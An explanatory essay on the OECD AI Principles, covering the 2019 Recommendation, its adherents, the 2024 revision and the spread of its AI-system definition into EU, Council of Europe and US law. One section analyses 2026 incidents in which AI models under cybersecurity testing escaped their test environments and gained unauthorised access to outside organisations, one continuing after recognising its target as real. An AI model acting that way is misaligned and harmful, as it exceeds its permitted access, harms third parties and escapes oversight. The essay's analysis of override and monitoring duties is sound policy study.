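# The OECD AI Principles: the 2019 Recommendation, its 2024 revision and its influence

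## How the Recommendation was made, what force it has and who adheres to it

The OECD AI Principles are ten provisions on how organisations should build and run artificial intelligence and on what governments should do about it. They are the substance of the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted on 22 May 2019 and revised in November 2023 and May 2024. Five, the values-based principles, are for everyone who builds, runs or is affected by AI systems. The other five are recommendations to governments, on matters from research funding to international co-operation. The Recommendation is not legally binding. Forty-seven countries and the European Union appear to have committed themselves to it politically, which makes them its "adherents".

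### The OECD and the force of its instruments

The OECD is based in Paris and works mainly by comparing countries. It collects statistics, reviews national policies and gives officials a place to negotiate common standards. Twenty countries signed its founding convention on 14 December 1960, and the OECD lists another 18 that have joined since. Every member government has a seat on its governing body, the Council. Once a year the Council meets at ministerial level, and it adopted the Recommendation at one of those meetings.

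The OECD has produced around 500 legal instruments since its creation, of which 270 were in force in mid-2025, according to a stocktaking for its ministers (OECD, 2025). The vast majority are not binding. According to the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Decision binds every member except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. One Decision, for example, controls shipments of recyclable waste between countries. A Recommendation creates no legal duty, but it is a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to carry it out.

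*Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a brief from the Brazilian think tank Instituto Talanoa, notes that the OECD cannot impose sanctions under a Recommendation or even a Decision. According to the brief, governments comply because the OECD publishes comparisons of their performance and they do not like to look bad in them.

Adherents implement some Recommendations much more fully than others. The OECD reports a "high level of implementation" for its non-binding standards, which it attributes to the evidence behind them, their adoption by consensus and periodic reviews. The individual reviews behind this self-assessment show more varied results. Adherents had implemented nearly all of a Recommendation on sustainable lending in export credits, but some adherents to a 1979 Recommendation on environmental impact assessment still had important gaps in 2024. The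 environmental case is probably the better guide to the AI Recommendation, because the AI text covers most of an economy, while the lending text concerns a narrow procedure that a few public agencies control.

The OECD's 2019 announcement, reprinted in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), cited as precedents the OECD Privacy Guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and the Principles of Corporate Governance, an international benchmark for regulators and investors. Both shaped national law without being binding. They show that OECD texts can lead to legislation, but the OECD chose these two successes itself, so they don't indicate how often its other texts have done so.

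### Whom the Recommendation addresses

The Council "recommends" that adherents promote and implement the values-based principles and implement the recommendations to governments in their national policies, whereas it "calls on" AI actors to promote and implement the values-based principles according to their roles. Only governments and the European Union have adhered, so a company has made no commitment under the Recommendation, even if its home government has.

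The OECD defines an AI actor as anyone who plays "an active role in the AI system lifecycle", expressly including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. The lifecycle covers planning and design, data collection, building a model or adapting an existing one, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. These phases often repeat and need not happen in that order. A bank that buys and runs a credit-scoring model is therefore an AI actor, as is the model's developer. The loan applicant is a "stakeholder", a wider class that includes everyone whom AI systems affect, directly or indirectly.

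The 2019 version of the lifecycle had two levels, with some phases nested inside others. The 2024 Report to Council, the five-year review on which the 2024 revision is based, proposed a single list instead (OECD, 2024). The OECD judged that this change would make the lifecycle clearer without altering its substance.

### Drafting, 2016 to 2019

The OECD began its work on AI with a Technology Foresight Forum in 2016 and a conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in 2017. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, a body of national officials that is now the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to set up an expert group to scope principles that would foster trust in AI and its adoption. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's final paper into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a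 special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it about ten weeks later, a year after the committee had agreed to convene the experts.

The OECD lists 55 full members of the group. Thirty-one represented 23 countries and two represented the European Commission, so governments and the Commission filled 60% of the seats, although several national delegates were academics. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the parent committee, led the group. The OECD's standing advisory bodies filled nine more seats: four for business (including IBM and Microsoft), two for trade unions, two for civil society and one for the technical community. The remaining 13 members were invited experts, including Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI; Verity Harding of DeepMind; researchers from MIT and Harvard; and an assistant director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations body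 for education, science and culture.

Of the 23 countries, only Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were outside the OECD. The Emirates' AI ministry hosted one of the four meetings. China and India had no delegation. The six non-members that signed up in May 2019 had none either, so they accepted a text based on other countries' preparatory work. Singapore adhered later, but Russia and the Emirates had not done so by the end of 2023.

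It is much harder to establish what the members argued about, because the OECD's published history gives dates, numbers and thanks but no disagreements. The group ran separate subgroups on two questions, "What is AI" and the AI system lifecycle, which suggests that it expected definitions to need the most work. It is also unclear how much of the final wording came from the experts. The OECD says in its 2024 Report to Council that they led the work, but the committee of officials produced the draft that went to ministers. Comparing the experts' text with that draft would be the way to settle the question.

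### Was it the first?

The OECD calls the Recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019), however, reported that the OECD had acted "after the European Union". The European Commission's high-level expert group had indeed already produced its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, but appointed experts wrote them, and member states never adopted them as their own.

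Two other texts come closer to undermining the claim that the Recommendation was first. In June 2018, the G7 leaders issued a "common vision" for AI at Charlevoix, Canada, but this was a summit statement by seven governments. In December 2018, a Council of Europe commission of member-state representatives adopted an ethical charter on AI, but it covered only judicial systems. Older OECD instruments on privacy, cryptography and digital security, which the 2019 preamble cites, also already applied to many AI systems. The claim is fair if it means that the Recommendation was the first general set of AI principles that a broad group of governments adopted as a formal instrument.

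### The G20 version

The G20, a forum of the largest economies that includes several states outside the OECD, took up the Recommendation within three weeks of its adoption. G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached a set of G20 AI Principles to their statement. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* describes these principles as non-binding and drawn from the Recommendation. G20 leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month.

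The annex published by the G20 (2019) closely follows the wording of the OECD's 2019 text. It has the same ten headings, apart from American spelling, and its provision on inclusive growth is identical. The annex, which China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted, even keeps the clause that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".

The G20 "supports" the five values-based principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The part of the document that would require governments to act therefore has the weaker status. The G20's annex also lacks the OECD's definitions, although it uses the terms "AI actors" and "AI system lifecycle" throughout, and no committee is responsible for reporting on what members do. The annex cites the 2019 wording, without the changes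 the OECD made in 2023 and 2024.

The G20 annex is the only link resembling a commitment that China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa have to the principles. None of the five was among the eight non-member adherents that the OECD named in December 2023, and the known additions since then are the European Union and Saudi Arabia. The five countries have given political support to the values-based principles in the first half of the annex, but they have promised nothing on national policy and have not taken on the expectation of best efforts that comes with adherence.

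India is a less clear-cut case than China because it takes part in the OECD's AI work through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). India was a founding member of this international initiative in 2020, and GPAI merged with the OECD's AI programme in July 2024. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, GPAI members take part on an equal footing, and the Recommendation is the foundation of their work. Countries that now apply to join GPAI must adhere to the Recommendation. India, Serbia and Senegal were already members, but none of them was on the OECD's list of adherents at the end of 2023.

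### Who adheres

OECD members became adherents when the Council adopted the Recommendation, while non-members adhere only if they choose to. The member and non-member totals have changed slowly, and some of the change is only existing adherents joining the OECD. Colombia and Costa Rica, for example, signed as non-members in 2019 and became OECD members in April 2020 and May 2021 respectively.

| Date | Adherents | Who they were |
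| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | 42 | 36 OECD members, with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania |
| December 2023 | 46 | 38 OECD members, with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine |
| May 2024 | 47 | The same 46 countries and the European Union |
| June 2025 | 48, by addition | The same, with Saudi Arabia |

The last row is a calculation, and published figures do not agree with it. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 adherents in August 2026, more than a year after Saudi Arabia joined. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) carried the Saudi announcement, which put the kingdom "among 10 non-OECD member states" that had adopted the text. Adding Saudi Arabia and the European Union to the eight non-members of 2023 gives ten, although the Union is not a state. If that is how the figure was reached, the right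 total is 48 and the OECD has not updated its page. Alternatively, the OECD's 47 may now count only countries, since the OECD has not always included the Union in its total. Its 2024 Report to Council, for example, referred to 46 adherents "and the European Union". On either reading, the adherents are 47 countries and the Union.

Five countries have joined since the Recommendation was adopted: Egypt, Malta, Singapore, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia. Not every EU member state has adhered. Agence Europe noted in 2019 that Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus were missing, and they were still missing at the end of 2023, although the Union has since adhered in its own name.

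The rule on GPAI membership now gives countries a practical reason to adhere. According to the OECD, Saudi Arabia adhered to the Recommendation in June 2025 and joined GPAI in February 2026, the same month as Malta. GPAI has 46 member countries plus the European Union, a total easily confused with the number of adherents in 2023. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine adhere to the Recommendation but are not in GPAI.

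## What the ten provisions ask and what the 2024 revision changed

The May 2024 revision kept the ten provisions of the 2019 Recommendation. It changed the wording of all ten, one of them by a single word, and moved two paragraphs from one principle to another. Agent Liability's *OECD AI Principles 2024 operators compliance guide* wrongly says that the revision raised the number of principles from five to seven, and it advises companies to look for gaps in their compliance with a sixth principle on security against attacks and a seventh on information integrity. Information integrity is covered in one paragraph of principle 1.4, whose heading has included security since 2019.

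The OECD (2024) announced the revision as a response to the emergence of general-purpose and generative AI. It had already updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The 2024 Report to Council reviews the provisions one at a time, proposes amendments and gives the reasons for each.

### The five values-based principles

Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, has the widest audience because it applies to all stakeholders, not only AI actors. Stakeholders should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as enhancing creativity, reducing inequality and protecting natural environments. The revision added the words "environmental sustainability" because the OECD considered the subject much more important than it had been five years earlier. Its Report cited the energy and water that AI computing consumes and the resulting emissions,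 and recommended reading the principle as an endorsement of energy-efficient designs. The principle's wording does not explicitly endorse such designs, and it does not require anyone to measure or disclose energy use.

Under principle 1.2, AI actors should uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law throughout the AI system lifecycle, and set up safeguards for them. The 2024 revision replaced the heading "Human-centred values and fairness" with one that mentions the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The new heading also adds privacy, which the OECD counted among the main concerns about generative AI.

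The revision also made two substantive additions to 1.2. AI actors should now address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", while respecting freedom of expression. According to the OECD, increasingly realistic synthetic content could distort public debate and markets, incite violence and threaten democratic processes. The word "amplified" seems to extend the provision to recommendation systems that spread falsehoods written by people. The provision does not specify how an AI actor should decide what is false or weigh that judgement against free expression.

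The other addition is an explicit call for safeguards to deal with "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse", since people can repurpose adaptable systems for tasks that the designers never planned. The 2019 version of 1.4 already mentioned "foreseeable use or misuse", but the call for safeguards makes it harder for a developer to treat the intended use as the limit of its responsibility. The revision also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The older phrase suggests that people make the decisions, while oversight may only mean supervising a system that makes them.

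Under Principle 1.3, on transparency, AI actors should provide meaningful information so that people can understand AI systems in general, know when they are dealing with one, understand outputs that affect them and challenge outputs that harm them. The OECD revised the principle in 2024 to clarify what AI actors should disclose for each purpose. General information should now include a system's "capabilities and limitations".

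Under the 2019 text, "plain and easy-to-understand information" was meant to help people hurt by a decision challenge the outcome. Under the 2024 text, it is meant to help everyone affected understand the output, and it covers data sources and processes as well as factors and logic. A bank would thus explain its credit model to successful loan applicants as well as rejected ones, but only "where feasible and useful", a qualifier that was not in the 2019 text. The information for people who want to challenge an output no longer has to be plain. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the change in purpose backwards, as a shift from understanding to challenging, and also reverses the change from "outcome" to "output".

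Principle 1.4 covers robustness, security and safety. AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety risks or, since 2024, security risks. The revision replaced two paragraphs of 1.4 with new ones. The more important is the safety clause, 1.4(b), which is discussed below. Paragraph 1.4(c) calls for mechanisms to "bolster information integrity" where technically feasible. The OECD's stated reason was that AI systems should not impair people's ability to find accurate, evidence-based and plural information. The paragraph gives no examples, but labels that show where an image came from would be one such mechanism.

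Principle 1.5, on accountability, was a single sentence in 2019, stating that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. It is now the longest of the five values-based principles, because the OECD moved traceability and risk management into it from 1.4. The OECD had concluded that both matter for all five principles and not only for safety. Traceability means keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can analyse a system's outputs and respond to questions. Risk management should be systematic and ongoing, and cover each phase of the lifecycle.

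Because of this move, counts of how many national measures "implement" a given principle are not comparable before and after May 2024. Giardini and Fritz had matched 74 types of regulatory requirement, found in AI rules around the world, to the OECD's principles. When they repeated the matching with the 2024 text, the share that fell under accountability rose by 8 percent to 32 percent, and by 16 percent in Canada and the United States (both increases are presumably in percentage points), even though no country had changed its rules.

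The revision also broadened the provision on risk management. AI actors should now adopt "responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for how companies should deal with harm connected to their operations, and co-operate, as appropriate, with suppliers, users and other stakeholders. The OECD had in mind hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. In the list of risks to manage, the revision replaced "bias" with "harmful bias", by which the OECD meant bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes. This is a sensible narrowing, because statistical bias in a model doesn't always harm anyone, but AI actors must judge which bias is harmful. The revision also added labour rights and intellectual property rights to the list, the latter because generative AI had made infringement a much more pressing concern. The provision does not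 settle whether training a model on copyrighted work is an infringement.

### The five recommendations to governments

Governments should pay special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises when they carry out these recommendations.

Under provision 2.1, governments should consider long-term public investment in research and encourage private investment. The revision added open science and open-source tools, which the OECD described as critical to AI's development so far. Under 2.2, governments should foster the resources that AI depends on, which the new text lists as data, AI technologies, computing and connectivity, and ways of sharing knowledge. The list reflects the growing importance of computing power and a wish to give a more diverse set of users access to it.

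The largest change is in 2.3, on governance. Governments should help trustworthy AI move from research into use, adapt their regulations, and let developers test systems in controlled environments. They should now also adopt "outcome-based approaches", which leave some freedom in how to reach a goal, and work with other jurisdictions towards interoperable governance. The OECD found the phrase "enabling policy environment" in the old heading so broad that it could refer to many policy areas outside AI. It also wanted to make clear that "interoperable" referred to rules, not technology.

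Provision 2.4 deals with skills and work. The revision added social protection to its list of support for displaced workers, and better public services to the aims of using AI at work. The Report concluded that adherents needed to do more to monitor AI's effects on jobs, but the revision did not add monitoring to 2.4. In 2.5, on international co-operation and technical standards, the revision only replaced "metrics" with "indicators".

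| Provision | 2019 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | "sustainable development and well-being" | "well-being, sustainable development and environmental sustainability" |
| 1.2 | "human determination" | "human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| 1.3 | Plain information for challenging an outcome | Plain information, "where feasible and useful", for understanding an output |
| 1.4(b) | Traceability (now in 1.5) | Ability to override, repair or decommission a system |
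| 1.4(c) | Risk management (now in 1.5) | Mechanisms to "bolster information integrity" |
| 1.5(c) | "bias" (then in 1.4) | "harmful bias", with labour and intellectual property rights |
| 2.1 | "open datasets" | "open-source tools and open datasets" |
| 2.3 | "enabling policy environment" | "enabling interoperable governance and policy environment" |
| 2.4 | "support for those affected by displacement" | The same, "including through social protection" |

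### The safety clause, 1.4(b)

The 2019 text had no provision for intervening when an AI system goes wrong. Its definition of the lifecycle noted only that the decision to retire a system could come at any point in its operation. Provision 1.4(b), added in 2024, calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that a system can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour".

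The OECD linked the proposal to discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. No other change in the revision came from these discussions. The OECD expected the subject to return at the next summits, in Korea and France.

The clause has a low threshold. It applies if a system risks causing harm or shows "undesired" behaviour, even when that behaviour poses no risk of harm. It must be possible to override the system, but whether and when to do so is a separate decision. The word "safely", which was not in the wording that the Report proposed, is a useful addition because switching a system off can itself be dangerous, for example if the system is balancing an electricity grid.

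The OECD's notes to the Recommendation describe the change as allowing people to override, repair or decommission systems "by human interaction", but the provision does not include that phrase, so an automatic cut-off would also fit it. The provision also does not call for any test of whether the mechanisms work. This matters because the worry behind it is loss of control, where a system gets round the controls.

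The clause also doesn't specify who should put the mechanisms "in place", whether the developer, the company that deploys the system or the operator of the data centre. Now that traceability and risk management have moved out of 1.4, the words "AI actors" no longer occur there. AI actors are responsible indirectly, through the Recommendation's general call on them and through 1.5(a), which makes them accountable for respecting the principles. The recommendations to governments contain no matching request to check that developers have such mechanisms. The nearest is 2.3(b), under which governments should review their regulatory frameworks "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

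### Applying the text to the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems. OpenAI called this a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, during tests of their hacking ability, Claude models reached the internet from environments that should have been closed and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 blog post that gives its authors' own views, also mentions incidents at Google and Meta.

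The Anthropic case makes the better worked example because the company published a timeline. The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, had left a connection open. Neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

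The following is a reading of the OECD text, not a finding by the OECD. The provisions apply because the definition of the lifecycle includes testing. Under 1.4(b), it makes little difference that Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because "undesired behaviour" does not depend on what a model believed or intended.

On a narrow reading of 1.4(b), Anthropic had what it needed, because it could halt the tests and did so within a day of looking. But nobody used that ability for about three months because nobody knew there was a reason to. An override is useless once a run has finished, so a mechanism that "ensures" a system can be overridden arguably has to include monitoring during the run. Anthropic itself listed real-time monitoring and checks on internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents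 or made them less likely. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves it unclear whether 1.4(b) required them. A developer who mistakenly believed the simulation was sealed could have argued in good faith that live monitoring was unnecessary.

One of the three models stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, while another also identified the target as real but continued. The first model's behaviour is welcome, but it is hard to count as a mechanism under 1.4(b), which concerns the ability to override a system whatever it does.

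Anthropic comes out better on traceability. Under 1.5(b), AI actors should be able to analyse a system's outputs afterwards, and Anthropic had kept records that allowed it to review 141,006 test runs and reconstruct what happened in the six that caused harm. The provision does not indicate how soon anyone should read such records, however, or whose inquiries a developer should answer. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, so they could not have inquired. (It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.)

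The most obvious shortfall is under 1.5(c), by which AI actors should manage risks in each phase of the lifecycle, including, "as appropriate", by co-operating with one another. Irregular, which ran test environments, was also an AI actor because it had an active role in the lifecycle. The failure occurred between the two companies, and the 2024 revision had extended the provision to cover such relationships. But 1.5(c) divides responsibility according to the actors' "roles, the context, and their ability to act", which does not settle who should have checked the connection. Anthropic chose to approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible. It informed the organisations it could reach on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, but none of the ten provisions expressly calls on a developer to notify victims or regulators, let alone by a deadline.

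*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the case under robustness, digital security and safety. It does not list accountability, even though the 2024 revision put traceability and risk management under that principle. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

### General wording and advanced AI

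The OECD's case for general wording is reasonable. Its blog post on the revision, *Evolving with innovation*, argues that flexible, non-binding principles let countries with different legal systems and capacities adapt them at a manageable pace, and that more prescriptive texts cope less well with rapid change. The agent incidents lend this some support. Provision 1.4(b) mentions no type of model, and it applied without amendment to systems much more capable than those of 2024, whereas a clause about chatbots would have become outdated. Detailed expectations can also go into other documents, such as the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 produced in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process.

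According to the same post, the principles address tangible risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy violations, and leave "hypothetical scenarios" to the OECD's work on possible futures. That is hard to reconcile with the history of 1.4(b), which came out of a debate about losing control of AI, a scenario many people in 2023 would have called hypothetical. In 2026 it was the clause most relevant to the news. If anything, this suggests that the OECD should have given such scenarios more room.

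Critics can point out that the ten provisions never mention general-purpose or generative AI, although the OECD presented the revision as a response to both. The provisions also contain no request to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, let outsiders examine it or report serious incidents. Some adherents asked the OECD to assess whether the principles were adequate for frontier models (the most advanced ones). Relying on risk management is also a problem. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé point out on the OECD's blog that conventional methods depend on estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, which nobody can do with confidence for many emerging AI risks. They favour making society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread, but little in 1.5(c) directs AI actors to do this.

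On balance, the revision addressed the right subject but recommended too little. It would be unreasonable to expect technical thresholds in a text that then had 47 adherents, including the European Union. But the OECD could have named AI actors in 1.4(b), called for monitoring and for tests of the override, and added notification of those harmed to 1.5, all without tying the text to any particular technology. The phrase "as appropriate" could then have applied to how to do these things instead of whether to do them. The next scheduled opportunity for changes may not come until the OECD's committee reports on the Recommendation, which it must do within five years of the revision (by May 2029) and at least every ten years after that.

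## How the OECD definition of an AI system entered later laws and frameworks

Lawmakers have copied the Recommendation's definition of an AI system more than any other part of it. The definition comes before the ten provisions and sets their scope. The OECD rewrote it on 8 November 2023, six months before revising the provisions, and versions of the new wording now appear in the European Union's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty and several US state laws. Governments also cite the principles but, apart from the G20 annex, they usually write their own.

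### The definitions of 2019 and 2023

| Element | 2019 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, with "content" |
| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
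| Variation | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

Removing "human-defined" is probably the most important change, because under the 2019 wording a developer could have argued that a goal nobody had set was not human-defined. An OECD blog post on the update gives two examples of implicit objectives. A self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules protects lives, although nobody has given it that goal. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers steer the training.

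The word "infers" emphasizes the input, which can be rules as well as data and can come from people or machines. According to the post, a system infers how to generate an output when it runs an input through one or more models and algorithms. For example, an image-recognition system runs a picture's pixels through a neural network to produce a label.

The word "content" makes it explicit that the Recommendation covers generative AI. The OECD regards text and images as technically a subset of the three older outputs, so in its view the definition already covered generative systems. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real, in the sense that a system can act in them and receive responses from them. "Adaptiveness" refers to systems that continue to change in use, such as a voice-recognition system that adjusts to its owner. The old last sentence could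 be misread as describing a single system whose autonomy rises and falls, and the new wording prevents this.

The OECD (2024) followed the revision with an explanatory memorandum in March 2024. In it, the OECD describes the definition as deliberately inclusive, covering both simple and complex systems, and accepts that lawmakers may need extra criteria to narrow it for a particular use. It leaves liability to each jurisdiction.

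### Two e-mail filters and a disputed boundary

A programmer might write an e-mail filter as a fixed list of rules, such as moving any message containing "lottery" to the junk folder. Another developer might train a filter on thousands of messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam, so that it learns which features tend to go with spam. The two filters might treat the same message identically.

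A trained spam filter is an AI system on any reading of the definition. It infers whether a message is spam, and its output changes a virtual environment, the inbox. It would still qualify if its developer froze it after training, because the definition does not require adaptiveness. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the AI Act's definition, give a trained spam filter as an example of a system that meets it.

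The hand-written filter is harder to classify under the OECD's text. It has an objective, an input and an output, so the answer depends on whether it "infers" anything. If inferring only means running an input through a model, a list of rules could count as a very simple model. EU law is clearer because Recital 12 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" to execute operations automatically, an exclusion the OECD's definition doesn't have.

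The OECD and the European Commission also place inference at different stages. In the OECD's image-recognition example, it happens when the system runs. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, so whether a system meets the definition depends on the technique the developer used. Regulators could therefore apply the same phrase and reach different results.

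Even within the EU, the boundary is unclear. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules collected from doctors, as AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. They also exclude a chess program that uses minimax, a method of searching through moves and counter-moves, although they list search methods among the techniques of logic-based AI.

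The Commission's guidelines exclude systems used to speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The exclusion could cover regression itself or only the tools that accelerate it. If it covers regression itself, a spam filter trained with logistic regression would not be AI, although it learns from labelled examples just as the spam filter in the Commission's own example does. The question matters to banks because they often use regression to score loan applicants, and the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

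The Commission supports its exclusions with two tests that are not in the Act's definition: whether a method has been in established use for many years, and whether a basic statistical rule could perform as well. Excluding a spreadsheet that calculates averages is sensible, but the tests are hard to derive from the Act's wording. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the definition.

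### The EU AI Act

The definition in Article 3 of the AI Act matches the OECD's 2023 text from "explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments". It differs mainly in its treatment of autonomy. The Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a 2019 phrase that the OECD had just removed. The OECD treats autonomy as something that varies between AI systems, while the Commission treats it as a condition that a system must meet. The threshold is low, so a system that depends on a person for its input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself.

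The recital states that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI" but does not name the OECD. The timing leaves little doubt that legislators meant the OECD. The OECD wrote in its post that its members pursued the update "urgently", before finishing their five-year review, and that it was a chance to align the definition with work in the EU and Japan. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the OECD expected the new wording to enter the Act. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act a month later.

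The borrowing went both ways. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already listed "content" among the outputs of AI. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" five months before the OECD adopted either phrase. The Parliament may have been working from OECD drafts, so it is hard to tell who wrote the words first. The OECD and the EU seem to have converged on a text, which the OECD then adopted in time for the EU to treat it as an international standard.

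The definition has applied since 2 February 2025 and remains in force unchanged. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the only changes to Article 3 were a rewritten definition of a safety component and two new definitions concerning company size. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows no change to the definition of an AI system.

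The OECD Principles and the EU's AI Act share a definition of an AI system, but its consequences differ greatly between the two. All five of the OECD's values-based principles apply to a trained spam filter, but none is a legal duty. The AI Act is binding, yet according to the Commission's guidelines the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under it, though companies must still support AI literacy among staff who work with such systems. The Act's heavier duties depend on further definitions, such as "high-risk", that the OECD did not write.

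### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the definition of an AI system in Article 2 from the OECD's revision of 8 November 2023, because of its quality and to help harmonise AI governance internationally. They also drew on the OECD's latest work for their list of lifecycle activities.

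The definition in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention matches the OECD's almost exactly. The legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the article as covering outputs that "may influence" environments, where the OECD has "can influence". The explanatory report then contrasts AI with software based on rules defined only by people, in nearly the same words as the EU's recital. The drafters thus combined the OECD's definition with the EU's explanation of it. They did not intend the definition to have universal meaning, and countries that join may specify it further in their own law as long as they do not limit its scope.

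The convention does not yet appear to be in force. The Council of Europe requires five ratifications, including at least three from its member states, followed by a three-month wait. By June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose latest entry dates from that month, lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count toward the required three.

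Parties to the convention share a definition of an AI system but can take on different obligations concerning companies. They must address risks from private actors, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act. Ukraine, which has signed but not ratified the convention, chose other measures.

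### US statutes

The US Congress copied the OECD's definition before the EU did, using the original 2019 version. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" in "real or virtual environments". It adds that such a system perceives an environment, turns its perceptions into a model and uses the model to formulate options. This description follows one that the OECD's expert group wrote in 2019. The experts allowed for models built automatically or by hand, but the Act mentions only automated analysis. A hand-written spam filter is therefore easier to exclude under the Act than under the OECD text.

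Congress did not update the definition when the OECD did, and President Trump's executive order on AI of January 2025 still used the 2020 act's definition. Federal law also has a separate definition, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which lists several kinds of AI. The 2020 act mainly organises federal research and imposes few duties on companies, so copying the definition did not make the OECD's principles law.

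State legislatures have used the 2023 wording. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs "for any explicit or implicit objective". Colorado enacted nearly the same sentence in 2024 in an act on high-risk systems, but the legislature later postponed the act's start date. California's general definition of AI, adopted in 2024, combines the phrase about explicit or implicit objectives with "engineered or machine-based system", a phrase from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

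These laws differ in what they require. Texas mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm, while Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. California used its definition again in a 2025 law on frontier models. Almost any modern AI model would meet that OECD-derived definition, so a threshold for the computing power used in training determines which models the law covers.

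### NIST, the UK white paper and national strategies

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed in the 2020 act. The framework is a voluntary guide that organises risk work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says it adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and an international technical standard. It also cites the OECD for its definition of AI actors and bases its description of the AI lifecycle on an OECD classification scheme. The four functions, which a company using the framework would follow, are not in the Recommendation.

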